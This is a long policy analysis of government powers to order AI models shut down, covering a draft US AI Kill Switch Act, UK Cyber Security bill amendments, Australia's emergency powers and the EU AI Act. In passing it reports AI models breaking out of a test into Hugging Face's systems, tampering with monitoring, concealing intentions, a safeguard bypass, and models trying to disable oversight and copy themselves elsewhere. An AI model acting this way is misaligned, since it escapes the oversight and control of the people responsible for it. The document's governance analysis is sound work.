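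The larger delay comes before the order, because the developer has 15 days to report an incident and the department can't act until it knows about it. To learn of an incident sooner, officials would still depend on calls like Amazon's in June.

A company contesting an order could move faster than the table suggests. It could request reconsideration within the hour, and the draft doesn't clearly require it to wait for an answer before going to court. A reconsideration request does not pause the order, but the company could ask the court for a pause, which the draft doesn't prohibit. The court would have no deadline to rule, and it took months over the Pentagon case. The order would have no expiry date, so it would remain in force until the Secretary withdrew it or the court set it aside. The draft states a right to petition only for the company that received the order, not for others that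 lose access to the model, such as a hospital or cloud reseller.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion over the 60 days from June 7 to August 6. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the shutdown controls, carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. The Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty, so neither would force a stop during an emergency. The higher penalty comes to $7.3 billion a year, and a company earning more than that from one system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines.

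The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief", which presumably includes a court order to comply. The draft excuses any violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose off switch failed when the government needed it might therefore escape any penalty by repairing the switch within that time.

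### Whether an order could reach a compute provider

A company that only rents out chips almost certainly falls outside the Act. Its customer operates the model, and the company does not offer the model to anyone. Its revenue comes from renting out the machines, though someone could argue that some of the rent derives indirectly from the AI system.

A cloud company that also sells access to a hosted model, as Amazon does with Claude, has a much stronger connection to the model because it offers it to third parties. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it probably operates it too. Whether the Act covers the company would then depend on its revenue and on whether sales of several developers' models count together.

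Even so, the Act would cover that company as a seller of the model. An order to Amazon would most naturally apply to its own hosted service, and Anthropic could keep serving customers directly from machines it rents from Amazon. An official could argue that Amazon must cut off those machines too, since the Secretary may order any proportionate action and the graduated measures include changing a system's compute allocation. But the Secretary may give orders only to the covered entity "at issue" in the incident, which seems to mean the company whose system misbehaved, usually the developer.

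CISA might try to add compute providers when it updates the definition, since it is allowed to weigh any factor it considers relevant. A court could well doubt that "update" allows an agency to drop conditions that Congress wrote. Congress could avoid that argument by naming compute providers in the bill.

A developer under a shutdown order could still ask its provider to switch off the machines, and might have to if its own controls had failed. This works only if the developer can be reached and cooperates. If not, Homeland Security has no clear power under the Act to order the provider directly. The Act requires developers to keep a working off switch in case they lose control of a system, but it does not name anyone else to receive the order if the switch fails.

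### Danger before an incident, and during a test

The sponsors describe a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a power over models that the government considers too dangerous. The draft is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the passage on controls that companies might have to build. Another provision does cover future events, allowing the Attorney General to sue over a violation of the Act that is "about to occur". A court comparing these passages would probably conclude that the Secretary must wait until an incident has happened.

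How much this matters depends on the danger. A model that has tampered with its monitoring has already caused a covered incident, even if it has hurt no one. A model that obeys its user is a harder case. If intelligence officers learn that a criminal group plans to use one to attack a city's water supply tomorrow, no incident has occurred yet. The bypass that Amazon reported in June doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of covered incident, so Commerce might still have turned to export law with this Act in force. The sponsors' claim that the bill addresses the problems behind the June order is therefore doubtful.

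They make the same claim about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the company's systems. All four kinds of incident exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Some exclusion makes sense, because without one developers would have to report every test in which they got a model to misbehave. But OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The drafters probably weren't thinking of this case. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft came three days before Hugging Face's disclosure.

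Broadband Breakfast gives two reasons the draft might not cover the attack: it began inside a test, and one of the models was unreleased. The second reason seems weaker. The draft defines a covered system by what it cost to develop, whether or not anyone can buy it. The condition about offering a system to others is part of the definition of the company, and OpenAI could qualify through the products it already sells.

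On the first obstacle, OpenAI could argue that hacking was the purpose of the evaluation and the attack was part of it. The department could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which another company's servers are not. The department's argument seems stronger, but the draft does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still contest the point. Officials would have to resolve the question at the start of an emergency. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a system affects anything outside its test environment would remove the doubt.

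### Protection against a political order

The Act would restrain officials more than the June letter did. The Secretary would have to identify a particular kind of event and respond in proportion to it. The government would find it hard to keep an order secret, because the company must notify users where practicable. The order also wouldn't depend on anyone's nationality. Writing in Lawfare about the June controls, Rozenshtein warned that rules based on nationality might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

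The safeguards inside the government are much weaker. The Secretary must consult two officials, but the president appoints both, and neither can block an order. A request for reconsideration goes back to the Secretary, who can refuse it by doing nothing. By contrast, another House bill, the American AI Security Act, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release but let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

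Congress would receive a report naming the company, the Secretary's determination and the actions ordered. The draft sets no deadline for the report, so it could arrive months after the model was back in service. The draft also does not require a public version, and non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

The Act also does not prevent selective shutdowns. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that the June controls covered only Anthropic's models, though the same bypass worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Under the Act, the Secretary could likewise stop one company's model and ignore an identical incident at another.

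The reporting duty could make this easier. Because the definition of "incident" is so broad, the department would accumulate a file of minor events at each developer, any of which might technically support an order. The main obstacle for a Secretary with a grievance would then be proportionality, judged by a court that in April gave little weight to one company's financial losses. Companies would therefore have a reason to classify awkward events as testing.

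The department could also fail by not acting, since the Secretary "may" give an order but never has to, even after a catastrophe. CISA might lack the people to judge whether a model has concealed an intention. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, who co-wrote the American AI Security Act, has called for more staff, technology and funding for the agency. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a Republican bill that would set up a pilot programme at CISA to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies.

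### Supporters, critics and prospects in Congress

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that no current law guarantees that developers can shut their own models down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust developers with more demanding work if those developers can stop their agents. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the advocacy group FLI, points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

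The press release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the release describes it, the question was about what developers must build, so we can infer little from it about whether voters want Homeland Security to decide when developers use the capability.

A stronger argument for the bill is that officials showed in June that they will use whatever law is available to stop a model. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Even with the gaps in this draft, a statute with a defined trigger and a route to court would improve on this.

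Published criticism of the bill itself is sparse. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of continuity for businesses that depend on a model. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. In an emergency, however, only the proportionality requirement would protect those businesses, and they might not be notified until after the model had stopped.

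Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PRIA lists 12 cosponsors as of October 19, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants the bill passed in the current session, but that looks unlikely with the new Congress beginning on January 3. The committee's Republicans have been promoting measures such as the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, but give it no power to regulate or enforce.

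The bill's chances may improve in 2027, when Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for mandatory kill switches but thinks divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain. Trump would still have to sign the bill unless Congress overrode his veto.

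### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's own initiatives in the autumn of 2026 gave no one new power to order an AI workload stopped. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for advanced AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

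The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks these controls, an independent outside auditor assesses them, and a board committee ensures that any problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

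A board committee could presumably press management to suspend a model, but that would be the company's own decision. The accord does not cover compute providers acting against a customer's model, and Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest compute providers, did not sign it. The accord allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, but the steps it lists are controls and audits and do not include a shutdown power.

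Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. Its job is to coordinate federal policy, and none of its announced tasks gives it authority to issue orders to companies.

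The group could still affect who gives such an order. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and system failures, and recommend better responses, including "under authorities it already has". Those authorities include export control, so the group might advise on the next order like the one in June. Clayton would also be one of the two officials consulted under the Kill Switch Act. None of the group's four leaders comes from Commerce, which gave the June order, or from Homeland Security, which would give orders under the Act. The group has 120 days to recommend a federal role in overseeing AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

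## Ministers and data centres: the UK's proposed power and Australia's existing one

In 2026, members of both Houses of the British Parliament tried to give a minister the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The order could have gone to the operator of the building or the machines, so it could have worked without the developer's help. The government rejected the idea in September. Australia has had a more general emergency power over critical infrastructure since 2021. That power probably covers compute providers, although its drafters were mainly concerned with hackers.

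The British proposals were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of companies that run essential services such as energy, health and transport. The bill adds data centres to those services.

### What new clause 12 would have allowed

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres or of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre". Any of the senior ministers who hold the title of Secretary of State can use a power worded this way. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled the new clause for the stage at which the whole House of Commons considers amendments. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent added their names.

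The minister could have used these powers only in an "AI security or operational emergency", which means having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- One or more of the computer systems that essential services rely on have suffered a "security or operational compromise".
- The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system acted autonomously.
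- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk. That means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or critical infrastructure, of significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence, or of severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This test is much harder to meet than the one in the draft American AI Kill Switch Act, under which a model could qualify merely by hiding a capability. It also covers a criminal group using a model that follows its instructions, a case the American draft handles badly.

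The compromise would have had to exist already, but the bill defines the word broadly. According to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), a compromise includes anything that enables unauthorised access to a system. If a model had planted a back door in a power company's network, the minister would not have had to wait for someone to use it. A credible warning that criminals planned to use a model the next day would not have been enough. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July probably wouldn't have met the test either, since the company is not obviously an essential service and the known damage fell well short of a catastrophe.

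The regulations would also have had to require operators of data centres used to train, deploy or run AI to have equipment capable of carrying out a shutdown, maintain a secure channel for the minister's instructions, and hold regular emergency exercises. Neglecting any of these duties would have been a criminal offence. These preparations might have saved more time than the legal power itself. In June, US officials needed about 75 minutes just to get Anthropic's chief executive on the phone.

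Resuming operations would have taken longer than shutting down. A data centre's operator would first have had to follow a "post-mortem" process that included reporting the incident and taking measures to prevent it from happening again. That is sensible after a real emergency, but the clause has no shorter procedure for a direction that turns out to be a mistake. After a false alarm, every tenant would have had to wait while the operator took measures to prevent a recurrence, even though no emergency had occurred.

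Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister would have had to lay before Parliament a report containing the direction and the reasons for it, and try to arrange a debate in each House. The American draft sets no such deadline. The British clause has no exception for secret material, which protects against secret orders but would have been awkward if the evidence came from an intelligence agency.

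### Gaps in the drafting

The clause says regulations "may" confer a shutdown power, so passing the clause would not itself have created one. A government could have left it unused for years, and a minister facing an emergency in the meantime would have had no more authority than before.

The clause also seems not to cover models in training. It defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to companies that run essential services. A model still in training is available to neither group, and the same is true of a finished model that a developer keeps for its own research or sells only abroad. Closing the whole data centre wouldn't avoid this limit, because the definition of an emergency also requires the AI system behind it to be one "used or deployed by a data centre". The duties to install equipment and hold drills expressly cover training.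 An operator that hosted only training runs would therefore have had to install and test shutdown equipment, even though the minister might have had no power to order its use.

A similar mismatch affects the courts. The clause lets the High Court confirm, vary or cancel the government's requirements, add its own, and order compensation. But a company has an express right to seek these orders only after officials have used the enforcement powers in subsection (6). Those powers let the minister, or someone the minister has chosen, close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believe an operator has broken its duties on equipment and drills, or may be about to.

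A shutdown direction under subsection (1) does not carry the same right. An operator that obeyed one could seek judicial review, but that tests only whether the decision was lawful, and English courts do not normally award damages just because a decision was unlawful. An operator could therefore ask for compensation if officials had switched off its machines by force, but probably not if it had cooperated. The regulations might have corrected this, but the clause did not require them to.

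The offence has the same weakness, because it covers breaking the rules on preparation but does not expressly cover ignoring a shutdown direction. Subsection (6) partly makes up for this by letting officials act on the machines directly, which the American draft does not. But they could do so only if they believed that the operator had also failed, or was about to fail, in its duty to prepare.

The clause doesn't require the minister to choose the narrowest shutdown that would work, consult anyone first, or end a direction by a certain date. This matters because one company often owns the building and supplies the power and cooling, while its tenants own the servers. The owner can cut the electricity to a room, but it can't shut down a single model. Only the cloud company or the developer could carry out an order to shut down a particular "AI system", yet the duties to prepare fall on the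 data centre's operator. A minister in a hurry might well find it easiest to close the whole building, which would do the most damage to unrelated customers.

### The Commons and the Lords

The Commons debated the clause on June 16, along with many other amendments. In Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel points out that having data centres on British soil allows the government to regulate them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was more worried that a foreign decision could disrupt British public services. Her example was the US government's decision four days earlier to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. She also quoted an estimate by Britain's competition regulator that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. A British minister's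 order to suspend a workload on a public cloud would therefore probably go to an American company.

The bill went to the Lords without a shutdown power, but the Commons had not rejected one, because MPs did not vote on new clause 12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on three other amendments that day. The first, for a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, lost by 77 to 255. The second would have created a register of hostile foreign powers. The third, on sharing data with countries that do not guarantee fair trials, lost by 162 to 246, according to Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026).

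Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea there. His amendment would have given the state a legal mechanism to halt a malfunctioning model, and he also wanted the government to be able to close data centres that threaten national security, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* quotes him telling peers that the British authorities had "no specific agile statutory mechanism" for forcing a shutdown.

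The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or to the country's security. Ministers could probably use it to order a data centre to shut down. But they would first have to conclude that existing law was inadequate and write the regulations, and Parliament would have to approve these within days of receiving them. The Act is therefore a possible fallback in a crisis that lasts a week, but poorly suited to one that lasts an afternoon. No government has made emergency regulations under it, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

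Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers to switch off AI systems and data centres were a "necessary safeguard" but solved only half of the problem. He sees the other half as Britain's dependence on foreign technology, which he wants the government to reduce by buying from British suppliers. Civo could benefit from that policy. His support for the emergency powers is more credible, because Civo could receive an order under them.

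The bill was then in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote and a single objection blocks an amendment. Clement-Jones would have needed to bring his proposal back at a later stage to win a vote over the government's opposition. Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill that would in effect stop the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported Sobel's bill.

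### Why the government refused

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, answered on September 11. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and reports the spokesperson's view that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop anyone developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies have a clear responsibility to build safe products and invest in security. The government would rely on long-term scientific work, including that of the UK AI Security Institute, and on the bill's general improvements to cyber defence. Officials said they were still considering "targeted interventions" for the most serious risks, provided these were proportionate.

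The main objection is correct about models that run abroad. If a model on servers in Virginia attacks a hospital in Leeds, a British minister can't shut them down, and blocking British customers from using the model won't stop the attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects very powerful AI soon, told the BBC that cutting off access in an emergency would do little to protect a country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. He saw more promise in AI companies working together.

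But new clause 12 was mainly meant to let a minister stop machines in British data centres, rather than to block access. That power would still be useful in Britain even if machines elsewhere kept running. The objection would be stronger if hardly any dangerous workloads were likely to run in Britain, or if any dangerous model were likely to copy itself abroad before a minister acted. The Cabinet Office made neither argument in its statement. It also did not address the harm a mistaken order could do or the risk of a politically motivated one, which seem to be better reasons for hesitating over this draft.

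On October 19 the government tabled its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry. The amendment as reported gives nobody the power to order a suspension, though better information would help any authority that had to decide on one. The bill had not become law at that point.

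### National-security directions under Part 4

The UK government may soon gain a power to order shutdowns, though the power isn't labelled that way. Clause 43, in Part 4 of the bill, would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies, including those that run large data centres, in response to risks to national security. No one has suggested that ministers wrote the clause for runaway AI, so whether it would work depends on the source of the danger.

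The UK's proposed power in clause 43 would probably work if the AI system had compromised the data centre's own systems. For example, if a model escaped from its customer's account and took control of the software that manages the building's servers, the operator's own network would be insecure. A direction to isolate or switch off the affected machines looks like a natural use of the power in that case. It is less clear that clause 43 would help if the model attacked outside victims while the data centre worked as designed. The clause addresses risks to the systems that a regulated company relies on, and the systems at risk in this case are the victim's. A minister could direct the victim to disconnect itself, but might struggle to justify an order to the data centre.

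In the Lords, the government proposed widening Part 4 so that ministers could also give directions to companies that no regulator yet supervises, if the minister considers their work essential to the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. Regulations would first have to name the company or describe its type, and both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect at once, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The 28 days do not include any period when either House is away for more than four days, so regulations made at the start of the summer recess could last into the autumn.

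A second group of government amendments would create "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister tell a company to stop using, remove or disable another company's goods or services if these could endanger national security. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* quotes Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, describing the amendments as a parallel regime for high-risk vendors. A minister could use such a direction to make a water company stop using a particular AI model. It would be much harder to use against a compute provider, because a developer that rents machines is the provider's customer, not its supplier. If a cloud company also resells the developer's model, a minister could order it to stop, but the machines the developer rents would keep running.

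Vendor-related directions would have some safeguards that new clause 12 lacks. The minister would have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate, consult both companies as far as practicable, and give them a reasonable time to carry out any required action. But there are broad exceptions. The minister could skip the consultation or withhold the reasons on national-security grounds, and could forbid the company to reveal that the direction exists. The government would normally publish a notice summarising each direction, with exceptions for national security and commercial harm.

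Ministers have been less definite about what Parliament would see of clause 43 directions. In February, an MP on the committee examining the bill asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise directions even when the government had redacted them, and the minister said yes. A follow-up letter on February 19 was more cautious, as an MP complained in the exchange recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The letter described laying copies before Parliament as the government's "default position", with a possible exception for national security that new clause 12 would not have allowed.

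A company would have few ways to contest a direction on its merits. Clement-Jones proposed a right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a senior administrative court, which could have replaced the minister's decision with its own. The Lords' Constitution Committee had recommended this. But the appeal would have covered only a formal finding that a company had disobeyed and any resulting fine. A data centre that had obeyed a mistaken order to switch off could not have appealed and would have had to seek judicial review instead.

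### Ofcom's part

The bill makes Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, responsible for data centres. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) that medium and large data centres serving outside customers, and very large ones serving only their owners, would have to manage their security risks and report incidents to Ofcom. The bill as introduced set the thresholds at 1 megawatt of electrical capacity for centres serving outside customers and 10 megawatts for those serving only their owners. Heim and colleagues estimated that a large training run would use 60,000 H100 chips, which draw about 42 megawatts before counting any other equipment. Any frontier cluster in Britain would therefore come under Ofcom's supervision, even if its developer owned it. Baroness Kidron, an independent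 peer, proposed an amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) that would let Ofcom also regulate smaller centres whose failure would do serious harm.

In an emergency, Ofcom would mostly support the Secretary of State rather than decide on a direction itself. It would already know who operates each large data centre and whom to call, and the Secretary of State could tell it to check that a company was obeying a direction. Ofcom might not be the first to hear of the danger, because operators report incidents that affect their own services. If a customer's model is attacking somebody else, the data centre's operator may have no incident to report and may not know about the attack.

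### Australia's emergency power

Part 3A of Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives the federal government emergency powers over companies that own or run critical infrastructure. Parliament added it in 2021 for serious cyber incidents and widened it in late 2024 to cover other kinds of incident.

The Home Affairs Minister must first be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it has affected, is affecting or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. The minister must also be satisfied that there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and that no other federal, state or territory regulatory system can offer a practical and effective response. Because the incident need only be imminent, the minister could act on a warning of an attack expected the next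 day, which neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor new clause 12 clearly allows.

The minister doesn't give the orders, and can't start the process alone either. The head of the Home Affairs department, a career official called the Secretary, applies for an authorisation and then uses it. There are three measures, of increasing severity:

| Measure | What it allows | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | The Secretary requires a company to hand over information about the incident | Home Affairs Minister |
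| Action direction | The Secretary requires a company to do a specified thing, or not to do it | Home Affairs Minister |
| Intervention request | The Secretary asks the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic-intelligence and cyber agency, to act on the company's computers itself | Home Affairs Minister, with the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister |

An order to suspend a workload would be an action direction, so it would not need the Prime Minister's approval. Joint approval is required only when the government intends to act on the computers itself, for example by changing how one works or disconnecting it from a network. In that case, the minister must also conclude that an action direction would not be a practical and effective response. Direct intervention suits cases where a provider refuses to obey or has lost control of its own systems.

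Before authorising an action direction, the minister must be satisfied that the company is "unwilling or unable" to take all reasonable steps to respond. This keeps the power a last resort, since a company willing to deal with the problem gets the chance to do so. The direction must also be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.

A compute provider that suspends a customer at an official's request may face a claim for breach of contract. If it acts in good faith under a direction, the Act protects it from being sued for damages. A cautious provider therefore has a reason to want a direction, but the condition rules one out if the provider says it is willing to act. In practice, its lawyers would probably say that it was unwilling to act without a direction, and the minister would probably accept that, though the exchange would take some time.

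Normally the minister must send the company a draft of the authorisation and give it 24 hours to comment. The minister can skip this step if the delay would frustrate the authorisation's purpose, as it almost certainly would if a model were attacking hospitals. In urgent cases the minister can also give the authorisation orally and put it in writing within 48 hours. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, and the minister must revoke it earlier if it is no longer needed, but can also give a new one. Disobeying an action direction is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the company took all reasonable steps to comply.

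A company has limited opportunities to appeal. Parliament excluded Part 3A decisions from the ordinary federal statute on judicial review, and no tribunal can reconsider them on their merits. The constitution still guarantees a company's right to ask the courts to rule that the minister or the Secretary acted outside the law. No Australian government is publicly known to have used the power to make a company act, so the courts have had no occasion to interpret "unwilling or unable".

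### Whether an AI cluster would qualify

The Act lists data storage and processing as a critical sector, but counts only some data centres as critical assets. A commercial provider's data centre qualifies if the provider knowingly uses it wholly or primarily to serve government customers or to handle business-critical data for operators of other critical infrastructure. A cluster that a private AI developer rents to train a model would not normally meet this definition.

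In Australia, an incident must affect a critical asset, such as a hospital or an electricity network, before the minister can authorise directions, but those directions can also concern other assets in one of the critical sectors. A commercial data centre that rents out computing power seems to belong to the data sector even if it isn't a critical asset itself. So if a model on a rented cluster in Sydney attacked the electricity network, the minister could probably authorise an order to the cluster's owner. Clause 43 of the British bill handles this situation poorly.

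A developer that runs its own cluster for its own research is a harder case, because it may not be providing a data service to anyone. The power is also of little use while the danger remains inside the laboratory, because a model that has disabled its monitoring but has not yet threatened anything outside the developer's network does not clearly put a critical asset at risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover that model as soon as its developer met the revenue condition. As the Cabinet Office said of Britain, a national power can do little about machines in another country.

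### One minister or several

New clause 12 would have left the decision to one minister at every stage, including when officials enter a building and turn off the machines. Australia requires two people for an order to a company and four for direct intervention, counting the Secretary who applies.

The Prime Minister and Defence Minister can agree orally, so requiring their agreement adds only the time it takes to reach them, perhaps an hour in a difficult case. That might still be too long if a model were copying itself to other machines, so there is good reason not to require their agreement for an ordinary, reversible suspension. Sending an intelligence agency into a private company's computers is more serious, and an hour's delay seems justified to have the two ministers review the decision.

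Joint approval gives limited protection against a politically motivated order, because the Prime Minister chooses the other two ministers and can replace them, and all three belong to the same government and hear the same briefings. They are more likely to catch one minister's hasty mistake than to stop an order driven by a grievance they share. Involving more people can achieve little by itself, as the American order in June shows. Senior officials met before Commerce acted, but there is no sign that this made the order narrower or the evidence stronger.

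The Secretary's role may be the more valuable check. A minister who wants to punish a developer would first need a senior official to apply, and that official could later have to defend the application in court or before a parliamentary committee. The Secretary is still not fully independent, since Australian governments can and do remove department heads.

The 20-day limit is useful for a different reason. It requires the government to decide again, using whatever it has learned since, so an order doesn't continue just because nobody wants to be the person who lifts it. But 20 days is a long time for a company whose main product is offline. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so Australia's limit would not have ended them any sooner. A first order of 72 hours would make more sense for an AI workload, because engineers can often check the alleged fault within a day or two.

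Neither scheme requires the minister to obtain a technical opinion that the AI system is causing the harm. Under the UK's new clause 12, reasonable grounds would have been enough, whoever supplied them. In Australia, the minister must be satisfied that a company can technically carry out the order, but the Act doesn't say who should establish that the right machines have been identified. A minister would have to rely on others for that, and they may well disagree in the first hours.

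## Regulators and AI safety institutes: the EU, the US and the UK

Regulators and AI safety institutes employ people who could tell a minister whether a model is causing a particular harm. In the European Union, the office that tests models is part of the body that can order their withdrawal from the market. The US and British institutes also test frontier models, often before release, but cannot give orders.

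### From an alert to a withdrawal

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties, mostly through its AI Office. The Act calls a model's developer its "provider", so a compute provider that only rents machines to a developer is not a "provider" under the Act.

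A case could start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. According to the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and reasons and name a contact at the developer. A majority of the panel's members must support it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can also act without one.

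The next step is usually a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* leaves asking the developer for access and appointing outside experts to the Commission.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This is the closest the procedure comes to a data centre, but the developer has to arrange the access, which is for inspection and doesn't entitle the Commission to switch anything off.

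The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a developer that fails to comply, intentionally or through negligence, faces a fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million.

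| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel, by majority | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | The Commission sets one each time |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office; the Commission requests access | The Commission sets one for access |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Commission | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | At least 21 days for the developer to answer preliminary findings |

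In EU product law, a withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, and a recall takes it back from existing ones or disables it. For a model that customers use over the internet, both mean closing the service in Europe. The machines could keep running and serving customers elsewhere. A cloud company that resells the model would probably hear about the measure from the developer, as Amazon did from Anthropic in June.

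A model that a developer keeps for its own research isn't on the market, so there is nothing to withdraw. Article 93 might still help, because it also lets the Commission request "mitigation measures", though only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Those measures could plausibly include pausing a training run, but the developer would still have to carry out the pause.

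### How quickly the Commission could act

The Commission could skip much of this sequence. It doesn't need an alert, and the AI Office's "structured dialogue" with a developer before each step is optional. The paragraph on withdrawal, unlike the one on mitigation, does not mention an evaluation.

Developers have a right to be heard. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them, where needed, the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. That regulation normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. The 21 days in the table apply only to fines, so they would not delay a withdrawal.

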